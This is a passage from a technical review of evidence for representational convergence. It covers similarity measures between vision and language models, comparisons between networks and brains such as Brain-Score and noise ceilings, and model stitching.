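In the small gallery, an image and its caption shared 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. In the largest, they shared 0.08, or about one neighbour for every 12 queries. When the number of neighbours, k, was set to 1% of the gallery, the score was roughly the same at every gallery size.

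The measure need not drop so sharply as the gallery grows. When Koepke and colleagues compared two models of the same modality in galleries of up to a million, the scores fell by half at most. With k = 1, scores between OpenLLaMA models of 3 and 13 billion parameters stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and those between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These comparisons are lenient because models in one family share much of their training. Scores between DINOv2 and CLIP's vision model were lower, but still much more stable than those between vision and language models.

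The drop remained when the researchers reselected the best layers for each gallery size, used larger models or models from other families, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with generated descriptions of about 500 words. The longer descriptions did raise the scores.

### What the remaining overlap means

As the gallery grows, the overlap shrinks but becomes much larger relative to chance. Koepke and colleagues report an overlap about 800 times chance for 15 million items, but their score of 0.008 at k = 10 is about 12,000 times chance. Dividing 0.008 by the chance level for one million items gives 800, so they may have used the wrong gallery size. They argue that the ratio to chance is irrelevant in any case, because identical representations would match at every level of detail, and an overlap of about 1% is far from that.

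Enrichment helps show how coarse the shared structure is. If two models agree only on equal-sized categories, as in the earlier example, the score is about the number of categories times the chance level. The score of 0.135 in the small gallery would require about 14 categories. If the models shared only those 14, their score among 15 million items would be about 0.000009. The measured score of 0.008 is nearly 900 times higher and would require about 12,000 categories of 1,250 items each. Under this simple assumption, vision and language models share far more than a few broad topics.

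Duplicates may account for part of the excess. Koepke and colleagues note that most of the matches left in the large galleries were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. But a smaller experiment by Shi and colleagues also suggests agreement beyond a fixed set of categories. They used galleries of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. As the gallery grew 64-fold, the median score of 15 vision-language pairs fell about 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. If the models had shared only a fixed set of broad categories, the score would have fallen 64-fold, as the score expected by chance does.

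Neighbourhood size also affects how strongly agreement rises with capability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that within the original gallery the trend was clearest at k = 10, the closest 1%, and flattened at k = 100, the closest 10%. Among a million items, Koepke and colleagues found that better language models no longer aligned noticeably better with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the trend returned at k = 10,000, again the closest 1%. Agreement therefore seems to grow mainly at an intermediate level of detail, finer than the broadest groupings but coarser than the closest matches.

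Koepke and colleagues use this argument against the Aristotelian hypothesis. In their view, the local agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that does not both reflect the same coarse overlap. Their gallery results support this view of local agreement, since "local" agreement at the 1% level does not extend to much smaller neighbourhoods. But they do not explain why calibration affects the trends of CKA and mutual kNN so differently.

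### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues predicted in 2024 that alignment with vision would keep rising as language models improved. Koepke and colleagues repeated their set-up with 55 language models. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and checked whether it predicted the alignment of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest earlier model, on at least one benchmark.

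On four tests of reasoning and knowledge (ARC, GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2), R² for the newer models was between −1.75 and −0.58, which means that the line predicted their alignment worse than using their average would have. The newer models scored higher on the benchmarks, but their alignment with DINOv2 stayed roughly level. Leaving out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning did not help, as R² was then between −5.11 and −1.34.

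The trend partly continued on measures closer to predicting text, with an R² of 0.30 for HellaSwag and 0.49 for Wikitext. Whether the trend continues therefore depends on how we decide which language models are better. Koepke and colleagues focused on the reasoning benchmarks because newer models are close to the maximum on the others. But a model may get better at arithmetic without changing how it represents captions, in which case a flat line is weak evidence for or against convergence.

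The comparison used a fixed set of vision models, which may have limited alignment. The flattening appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the researchers did not test newer vision models alongside the newer language models. Huh and colleagues predicted that alignment would increase as both kinds of model improved.

### When one image has many captions

The original gallery consists of one-to-one pairs of images and captions, but many captions can describe an image and many images can fit a caption. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of this with a dataset that has two parts, one with 11 generated captions for each real image and the other with 12 generated images for each text prompt. They gradually added captions or images while leaving the other modality unchanged. They counted a match whenever the two models retrieved items from the same source, even if the exact caption or image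 differed.

Mutual kNN fell at k = 1, k = 10 and when k was 1% of the gallery. When a prompt has 12 images, the nearest neighbours of one image are often the other 11, while the nearest neighbours of the prompt have to be other prompts, so the lists differ even if both models represent the scene in the same way. A version that adjusts each neighbourhood's size to the local density of items stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a fault in the test and not as evidence that the models' representations differ.

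### Categories and finer distinctions

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose images have class labels, to separate coarse from fine agreement. They generated captions of different lengths and compared vision-language scores with a ceiling, the score that two good models of the same modality reach.

| Measure | Vision-language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 83–92% |
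| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within a class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | About 84% |

Similarity scores between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Two language models given the same captions had high similarity scores at every length, as did two vision models given the same images. Models within each modality therefore represent details consistently, and missing information in short captions does not fully explain the lower scores between modalities. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text lead to different arrangements of the same content. They compare these arrangements to the Umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world particular to each kind of animal.

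They also say that the gap is largest for the finest structure, but the figures don't clearly support this. Relative to the ceiling, agreement within classes was about as high as agreement between class averages. The lowest figure came from RSA on all images, where the two images in almost every pair come from different classes. The models may therefore disagree mostly about how individual images relate to images from other classes, such as whether a particular dog is closer to a particular sofa or to a particular tree.

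### Neighbours and distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis contrasts local with global structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, published in September 2026, argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. To find out which difference matters, the study adds a global measure that ignores distances, as well as versions of both measures that take distances into account.

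The global measure uses minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree links all n inputs with n − 1 edges and no loops, and the minimum one has the shortest total length. To build it, go through the pairs of inputs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless a path already joins them. For four inputs at positions 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line, the edges are 0–1, 5–7 and 1–5. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of edges that two models' trees have in common:

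overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

With the same calibration, spanning-tree overlap was significantly above chance in all of the same 204 model pairs and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with mutual kNN across the pairs was 0.968. The study concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, globally as well as locally.

To test distances, it gives each shared neighbour or edge a weight of

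exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the distances between the two inputs in each model, divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. The parameter τ sets how strict the comparison is. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

| τ | Share of mutual kNN that remains | Share of spanning-tree overlap that remains |
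|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter comparisons had to lower the scores, because every mismatch lowers a weight. They also weakened the rise in scores with model size at both scales, which is more informative. The pattern was similar with another distance measure and with 143 pairs of video and text models. Local and global agreement differed mainly under the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, where 89.7% of pairs were still above chance for neighbours and 40.2% for spanning trees.

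The three percentages for mutual kNN fit a simple pattern in which distances between shared neighbours differ across models by 15 to 20% on average. At τ = 0.01, the measure scores such a match close to zero. Whether a difference of this size counts as good agreement depends on how much the distances vary among neighbours. If all neighbours are at nearly the same distance, even unrelated models could match to within 20%.

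### Spanning trees and nearest neighbours

In their October 2026 reply, Shi and colleagues question whether spanning trees test global structure. If no two distances are equal, the minimum spanning tree always includes the edge from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example above, two of the three edges are nearest-neighbour edges, and only the edge from 1 to 5 connects two groups. Nearest-neighbour edges make up at least half of any such tree, and they made up about 85% in the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied.

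About 88% of the spanning-tree edges shared by a vision model and a language model were nearest-neighbour edges. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly repeats mutual kNN with k = 1, which helps explain why the two measures have a correlation of 0.968. Evidence for global convergence has to come from the remaining edges, called bridges. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more bridges than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grew with model size.

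Bridges do not seem much less reliable than other edges. They make up about 15% of each tree and 12% of the shared edges, so a bridge is roughly three-quarters as likely to be shared as a nearest-neighbour edge. Agreement may therefore extend beyond nearest neighbours, as the September study claims, though the study has not shown that this part of the agreement is growing.

### A lattice of criteria

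Shi and colleagues argue that the earlier studies conflict mainly because they set different standards for agreement. Each standard, which they call a criterion, specifies the relation to compare, how close the match has to be, and test details such as the layers, the number of neighbours and the calibration. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. For exact agreement, the relations can be ordered by strength.

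| Models agree exactly on | Measure based on this | What else they must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common scale | Linear CKA | Everything below |
| The order of all distances | RSA with rank correlation | Neighbours and spanning trees |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | Mutual kNN | Not the whole spanning tree |
| The edges of the spanning tree | Spanning-tree overlap | Not the k nearest neighbours |

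The last two relations are on separate branches and neither implies the other, so the criteria form a lattice rather than a single scale. Changing the size of the gallery also changes the criterion, because with k fixed at 10, models must agree over shorter distances in a larger gallery. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the drop found by Koepke and colleagues at least partly to this change of scale. On COCO, scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4% when k was the same share of the gallery. The two groups differ largely in emphasis, since Koepke and colleagues also describe their larger galleries as a test of finer detail.

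A perfect CKA is a stronger requirement than a perfect RSA, but this ordering does not carry over to scores below perfect. On ImageNet, vision and language models came closer to the ceiling on CKA than on RSA.

The lattice suggests one harmless explanation for low CKA between models with similar neighbours. One model might stretch the other's distances without changing their order. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simplified setting where two learners train on the same data with different contrastive objectives. In simulations with 270 million examples, none of 96 pairs of learners ranked the distances among eight test inputs in exactly the same order. With 17 billion examples, 94 pairs did, though their distances still differed.

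Real vision and language models differ in the order of their distances, not just in how those distances are stretched. Shi and colleagues first fitted a straight line between the two models' squared distances, then allowed any increasing curve. In the typical pair, the curve explained at most about another 0.1% of the discrepancy.

### Calibrating the best pair of layers

Shi and colleagues' other objection concerns the loss of the CKA trend after calibration. They show that when the inputs are shuffled, the expected CKA of two layers is exactly

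√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1).

PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions over which a layer spreads its variance. It is 10 for a layer with ten equally strong directions and close to 1 for a layer with one dominant direction. This value varies by layer, whereas the mutual kNN baseline is the same for all layers.

When researchers calibrate the maximum score over layers, the pair of layers with the highest baseline tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose the best pair scores 0.50 for a small language model and 0.55 for a large one, with a baseline of 0.10 in both. Calibrated against its own baseline, the score rises from 0.44 in the small model to 0.50 in the large one. But if another pair in the large model has a baseline of 0.30, the large model's calibrated maximum is 0.36, below the small model's 0.44. The shuffling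 test remains a valid test of whether the maximum exceeds chance, but the calibrated value is less suitable for comparing the strength of similarity across models.

To see whether this happens in practice, Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the CKA of the best layers and model size in four families of language models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
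|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, reversed or shrank in the three families where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. It persisted in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When the researchers used a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

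The evidence for this is limited. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA are represented by three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. The results for bias-corrected CKA, whose baseline is zero for every layer, are hard to reconcile. Calibration barely changed the trend within the four families, but in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* the correlation across all the models fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The two studies calculated the trend differently.

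The trends also depended on how Shi and colleagues preprocessed the activations. For the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend with model size was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN when they cut off unusually large activations, as in the original protocol. When they only scaled the vectors to unit length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. In this family, at least, whether larger models appear more aligned depends on how researchers handle a few extreme activations, even with mutual kNN, which had withstood calibration.

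### Whether similarity carries over between datasets

Most of this dispute concerns one set of 1,024 image-caption pairs, but the same models can score differently on other inputs. Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of vision models on ImageNet and found mutual kNN scores between 0.48 and 0.68 with one image per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty. When other images of the same class were available, they made up the full list of nearest neighbours in every model. The models agreed less when the neighbours had to come from different classes.

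Measured alignment also depends on the text. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the original Wikipedia captions with longer generated ones, RSA between vision and language models rose from 0.48 with the shortest captions to 0.64, and CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82. For sound recordings, which came with very short captions, better language models were no more aligned with the audio model. For videos, alignment rose slightly as language models improved. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found a clearer upward trend for videos, but only with the larger video models.

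In *Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of many pairs of vision models on one dataset and checked whether it predicted their similarity on another. Relative similarities carried over better for models trained on unlabelled images alone than for models trained to classify images or match them with text. Two classifiers that are unusually similar on one dataset may therefore not be on another.

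*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* gives a reason to expect such differences, since it argued that alignment depends on the inputs as well as the models. Koepke and colleagues found that three principal directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA on ImageNet. When they kept only those three, RSA between vision and language models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Each model used the remaining directions consistently, so they were not just noise. If two models shared three such directions exactly and had nothing else in common, their linear CKA on those images would still be 0.80.

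## Comparisons between networks and brains

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that machines and people arrive at the same summaries of the world, so comparing networks with brains tests it more directly than comparing networks with each other. It is also harder, because brain recordings are noisy and cover only a small fraction of the neurons.

### How a network gets a brain score

Researchers record brain activity while people or animals look at images, watch videos or listen to stories. They also run a network on the same stimuli. They can then compare pairwise similarities with RSA or CKA, as they would for two networks, but more often they use a regression to predict the recorded responses from the network's activations.

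Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks vision networks, works by regression. It covers the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe the procedure for V4 and IT:

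1. Take recordings of primates' responses to 2,560 images, from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT.
2. Give the network the same images, and choose one layer to represent each area.
3. On 90% of the images, fit a linear regression that predicts the electrodes' responses from the layer's activations.
4. Predict the responses to the other 10% and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Do this ten times.
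5. Divide the result by the highest score that is possible for that benchmark.

A separate behavioural test checks whether the network confuses the same objects as primates do.

A layer often has more units than the experiment has images, in which case many sets of weights fit the training images perfectly. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

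‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

X contains the network's activations, Y contains the recordings, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The score comes from new images, so memorising the images used to fit the regression does not raise it.

### Noise ceilings

A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict a recording exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach. Suppose a neuron's average response varies across images with a variance of 1, and each presentation adds noise with a variance of 3. If researchers average r presentations, the perfect model's correlation with the average is

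1/√(1 + 3/r).

The ceiling on the correlation is 0.50 for one presentation, 0.71 for three and 0.88 for ten. With ten presentations, a network's correlation of 0.44 is half the ceiling.

Researchers also use other brains as a reference. In Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues' *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), ten people watched three-second videos during fMRI scans. The paper's upper reference predicts each person's responses from the average of the other nine people's responses, and its lower reference predicts them from one other person's responses at a time. A network can score higher than either reference without being more like a brain than another brain is, because another person's recording is noisy and a network's activations usually are not.

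A noise ceiling also doesn't correct for a shortage of stimuli. Brain-Score's tests for V1 and V2 use 315 texture images, so each regression would be fit to about 284. A network that contained the right information could still score lower because the regression failed to find the right weights.

### What changes when one system is a brain

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Brain-Score's V1 test uses 102 neurons, while *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites an estimate of about 35 million in primate V1. Small stimulus sets also inflate ordinary CKA, as Murphy and colleagues showed with shuffled recordings. Noise that affects many neurons at once can look like shared structure, and Xiong and colleagues prove that researchers need two presentations of each stimulus to remove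 this bias from their kernel distance.

Regression also runs in one direction, from the network to the brain, so a network can get a perfect score while representing many things that are absent from the recording. CKA and RSA are symmetric, so this extra content can lower the score, but only in proportion to its effect on the similarities between stimuli.

### Trained vision networks and visual cortex

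Two studies from 2014 established this line of research. Yamins and colleagues used regression to predict neural responses in higher visual cortex, while *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used RSA. According to xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023), both concluded that deep networks trained on images have representations similar to those of the ventral stream.

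Later studies found that many different networks do about equally well at predicting brain responses. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures, before and after training, with fMRI responses to 62 images of objects. They also fitted the networks to the brain data by reweighting their principal components. After training and fitting, all nine predicted human IT well. When Han and colleagues ran networks of different designs on Brain-Score, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03 in V2, V4 and IT. In V1, networks with a front end built to imitate that area did clearly better.

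### Scale and training data

If networks and brains converge on the same model of the world, better networks should match brains more closely. Most early evidence came from networks that differed in size, training data and objective all at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues varied these factors separately by training eight versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch. They used regression to predict fMRI recordings of eight people who each saw 10,000 scenes, and MEG recordings of four people who saw 22,500 images.

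Training raised the average correlation with fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09, and to 0.45 in the best-predicted voxel. Larger models also did better:

| Version | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each step roughly quadruples the number of parameters, while the gains shrink from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002. The gains were largest in higher brain areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex.

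Raugel and colleagues also trained three otherwise identical models, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images, using 10 million images for each. All three became more like the brain during training, which supports convergence on features common to many kinds of image. But the model trained on everyday photographs scored highest, even in V1. Since people see the world from roughly the viewpoint of those photographs, this result also supports the objection that systems become alike because they learn from similar data.

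Gokce and Schrimpf tested scale more broadly, with over 600 models of many designs trained on different amounts of data. They fitted curves to the scores, where C is the amount of computation used in training:

- neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)
- behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

The neural score levels off at 0.48, less than half of the maximum, while the behavioural score keeps rising. Networks trained without labels showed the same pattern. The behavioural score is predicted to approach perfection, but on this curve halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times more computation, far beyond the range the study covered. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold at larger scales.

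The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because gains would be expected to shrink near a plateau, as they do in DINOv3. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) instead reports that more accurate networks have become worse models of IT and worse at predicting how similar people judge images to be. This behavioural result conflicts with Gokce and Schrimpf's only if confusing the same objects as people do and judging the same images similar are the same ability.

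Scale also has mixed effects on how well the order of a network's layers matches the order of visual areas in the brain. In DINOv3, early layers best predicted early visual areas and later layers best predicted higher areas, and this correspondence tended to be stronger in larger models. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that many other models lost this correspondence at larger sizes, although it improved in CLIP.

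### Language models and multimodal training

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies of language models, 22 of which used regression, to test predictions of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Several studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better, and in one the improvement was proportional to the logarithm of model size. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, came close to the best score. Training on many kinds of instruction improved brain scores by an average of 6% in one study but had no significant benefit in another that controlled for model size.

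The review concludes that the findings support the hypothesis but acknowledges that scale and skill do not fully explain the scores. Its evidence better supports the weaker claim that training on language makes models more predictive of the brain, but that the benefit of further scale is uncertain.

The hypothesis also suggests that models trained on several modalities should match brains better than models trained on one. Höfling and colleagues' comparison of 47 vision models offers limited support. CLIP was among the best, but V-JEPA 2, which learned from video without captions, had the highest overall scores. A model can therefore score high in visual cortex without learning from text. CLIP also trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, so its score may reflect the size and variety of its dataset rather than the text. According to *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026), studies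 of "omni" models, which handle several modalities together, show that their representations predict brain activity but do not show that brain data can make the models more capable.

### Convergence among models of brain recordings

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 networks trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, with each other and with vision and language models. The EEG came from six people watching the same 180 minutes of a television series, which gave 1,080 ten-second windows for the comparison among EEG models. The vision models received the video and the language models received captions.

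As a control, Waehner and colleagues shifted one recording, the EEG or the video, in time relative to the other, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This breaks the match between the two recordings but keeps each one smooth. Two unrelated recordings that change slowly can share many neighbours because each window is close to the ones before and after it. Shuffling would be a poor control here because it would remove that smoothness.

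Mutual kNN between one family of EEG models and DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but the score for the control, which used shifted recordings, rose about as fast. The larger EEG models had become more sensitive to time, but not clearly more similar to DINOv2.

EEG models that better captured standard features of the signal, such as its power in different frequency bands, were more similar to models from other families on both mutual kNN and CKA. They were also more similar to language models on CKA, but not consistently on mutual kNN. This is the reverse of the calibrated results for images and captions, where the trend remained for neighbour-based measures but weakened for CKA. The finding is tentative because it rests on six participants and one television series, but it shows that "local but not global" is not a general rule of convergence.

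### A test with known networks in place of the brain

If many networks predict the brain equally well, either they are equally good models or the scores cannot distinguish them. To test which explanation holds, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. A reliable score should then be highest for the candidate with the same architecture.

The six candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information across image patches without convolution or attention. Each served in turn as the target. The matching candidate had the same design and training data as the target but different starting weights, except that the MLP-Mixer target and its match had identical weights. The researchers recorded 3,000 units from each target layer as the networks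 processed 3,200 images of synthetic objects, and scored each candidate by its best layer.

These conditions were much easier than those in a real experiment. The recordings had no noise and covered far more units than electrodes do, and the right answer was always among the candidates.

Regression identified the correct architecture for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Some layers of ResNet18 best matched CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A researcher who saw this result for a brain area might conclude that the area uses recurrent connections, although ResNet18 has none. For other layers, the correct network scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

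CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for the targets tested, though some wrong candidates came close. The margin grew when the researchers used every unit in the target layers instead of 3,000. Part of the closeness may be an artefact, because the standard CKA formula they used can give inflated scores by chance in wide layers.

The choice of images also mattered. To measure it, Han and colleagues used an identifiability index,

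(matching score − average mismatching score) / (matching score + average mismatching score).

If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.14. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than images of texture and noise, even for early layers, which researchers usually compare with V1 and V2. Brain-Score tests those two areas with texture images. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain some of the difference.

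Neuroscientists rarely expect their candidate models to include the brain's exact architecture. They ask broader questions, such as whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three further targets, excluding each target's own architecture from the candidates. The table gives the number of target layers for which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

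| Target | CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 layer | 3 layers |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 layers | 6 layers |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 layers | 1 layer |

The two groups overlapped at almost every layer, even where their averages differed. The result of comparing only a few candidates from each group would therefore depend on which ones the researcher chose.

Han and colleagues found that AlexNet's regression scores for the monkey brain were about as high as its scores for another AlexNet. Li and colleagues had already found that linear maps from one network often poorly predict the individual units of another network with the same design. A regression score can therefore be as high as the score between two networks of the same design even when the systems compared have different designs.

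The convergence hypothesis predicts that different architectures become hard to tell apart as they converge on the same representation, so confusing ResNet18 with CORnet-S could be evidence of convergence. The similarity score could also confuse them because it is too insensitive to detect real differences. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need targets that are known to differ in what they represent, not only in how they compute it.

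### Rankings that depend on the measure

Regression and CKA can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the two-bit example, let X = (3s, c) be a recording of two neurons. Network P has the layer from Pair A, (s, 3c), and network Q has the one from Pair B, (3s).

| Network | Average regression correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.22 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Regression gives P the top score because weighted sums can recover both neurons' responses, while CKA again gives the top score to the layer that matches the high-variance bit. Neither score is wrong, but "most brain-like" means something different in each column.

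Höfling and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which the ranking of real models depended on the measure used. One of them, *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), points out that if two measures disagree, a researcher who reports only one may reach a conclusion that the other would contradict. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also warns that RSA, CKA and regression are not interchangeable.

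The measures also disagree about how close models come to the human reference, which is the similarity between two people. In Höfling and colleagues' data, the best models equalled or exceeded this reference in almost every brain area on regression, but not on RSA. The benchmark could therefore no longer measure progress by regression. V-JEPA 2 ranked first on both measures, so rankings do not always depend on the measure.

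Wu, Saha and colleagues (*Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models*, 2025) propose combining measures that capture different properties, such as geometry, single-unit tuning and linear decodability. Agreement among such measures would be stronger evidence than a high score on one. Agreement between RSA and CKA adds less because some popular measures are nearly identical, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out.

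### The objection from high-dimensional regression

A regression on a network's units can predict a neuron's responses even if the network and the neuron work by different mechanisms. Suppose a neuron responds to round objects. A layer may have no unit for roundness but thousands of units that respond to different edges and textures, and some weighted sum of these may track roundness closely across the experiment's images. The more units a layer has, the more sums are available to the regression, even if the network's weights are random. Testing on new images does not remove the advantage of having more units, because the same sum may work for new images of the same kind.

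Results from untrained networks show that the concern is real. DINOv3 reached a third of its final average correlation before any training, and Gokce and Schrimpf found high neural scores in untrained convolutional networks. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin and colleagues that compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same design and width. After this control for width, larger models no longer predicted brain activity better, and the contribution of training sometimes fell with size.

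Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, raise a related objection to Brain-Score. They ran a controlled experiment on the benchmark's IT data to find which visual features drive the predictions, and concluded that predicting IT well is not a good measure of alignment with IT.

### Replies and stricter tests

Defenders of brain scores can cite several results that width does not explain. Training tripled DINOv3's average correlation without changing its architecture. In one of the reviewed language studies, a wider model that was no better at its task could predict the brain less well than a narrower one. Other studies first predicted brain activity from simple features, such as properties of individual words, and then tested whether a language model explained what was left. The models explained some of it, which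 suggests that they capture more than those features.

Some evidence also suggests that alignment with the brain affects what models can do. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* cites an experiment in which reducing a model's alignment with the brain lowered its overall performance on more than 200 linguistic tasks. Such an intervention could also damage abilities unrelated to this alignment, so it needs a control that changes the model equally without reducing its measured alignment.

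Another reply is that a model can be useful even if it works differently from the brain. Han and colleagues accept that accurate predictions are valuable in practice and cite work that used networks to design images for controlling neural activity. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a model used as a tool from one that explains how visual cortex computes. They want stronger evidence for an explanatory model than ordinary brain scores, though such scores may be enough for a tool.

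Their proposal, alignment pattern analysis, uses the fact that each brain area resembles other areas to different degrees:

1. Choose the model layer that best matches an area, such as V4.
2. Score that layer against every visual area in a person's brain, which gives a list of scores.
3. Make the same kind of list for V4 in another person's brain.
4. Correlate the two lists.

A layer that matches V4 well but matches every other area equally well would pass an ordinary test and fail the new one. The lists varied very little from person to person, yet even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with nearly equal scores for a single area could differ sharply on the new test. The test does not require models to share the brain's architecture, so a defender of convergence cannot attribute the failures to irrelevant details of design.

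### What a brain score supports about shared abstractions

A high regression score supports the claim that a weighted sum of the network's activations can predict part of how the recorded activity varies across the stimuli, which is evidence of shared information in a linearly readable form. It does not establish a particular shared abstraction, such as "animal", because the score could reflect a correlated feature such as fur, as in Landau and Keren's argument about networks. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that RSA has a related problem, since two systems can get a high score even though they classify objects in qualitatively different ways.

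The distinction matters for AI alignment because of ontology identification, the task of finding where an AI system represents the concepts people use. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* reviewed the evidence with this problem in mind and found wide disagreement about how to measure and interpret the similarities. Even an undisputed similarity score could show only that a brain and a network both contain information about, for example, animals. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, both systems also use the concept of an animal. To test this, researchers must change the relevant activity in each system and check whether its behaviour changes as expected if it uses the concept.

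## Tests of whether one representation can stand in for another

A similarity score compares two sets of activations but doesn't show whether one could be used in place of the other. Some experiments test this directly by feeding one network's representation into another network's later layers, or by translating it into the other network's vectors. These tests come closer to measuring shared information because they fail if the information they need is missing, though how much they need depends on the task.

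### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced model stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. It connects the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver:

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Compute the sender's activations at a chosen layer and discard its later layers.
3. Add a small trainable map, the stitching layer, that turns these activations into a vector of the size the receiver expects.
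4. Pass the result through the receiver's remaining layers, and train only the stitching layer to do the task.
5. Test the stitched network on new data and compare it with the original receiver.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) call the difference in loss the stitching penalty:

penalty = min over s of L(A_{>ℓ} ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A).

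Here r is the sender's representation, s is the stitching layer, A is the receiver, and A_{>ℓ} is the part of A after layer ℓ. If the penalty is zero or negative, the receiver performs at least as well with the sender's representation as with its own. In convolutional networks, s is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which takes weighted sums of the features at each position in the image but cannot move information between positions.

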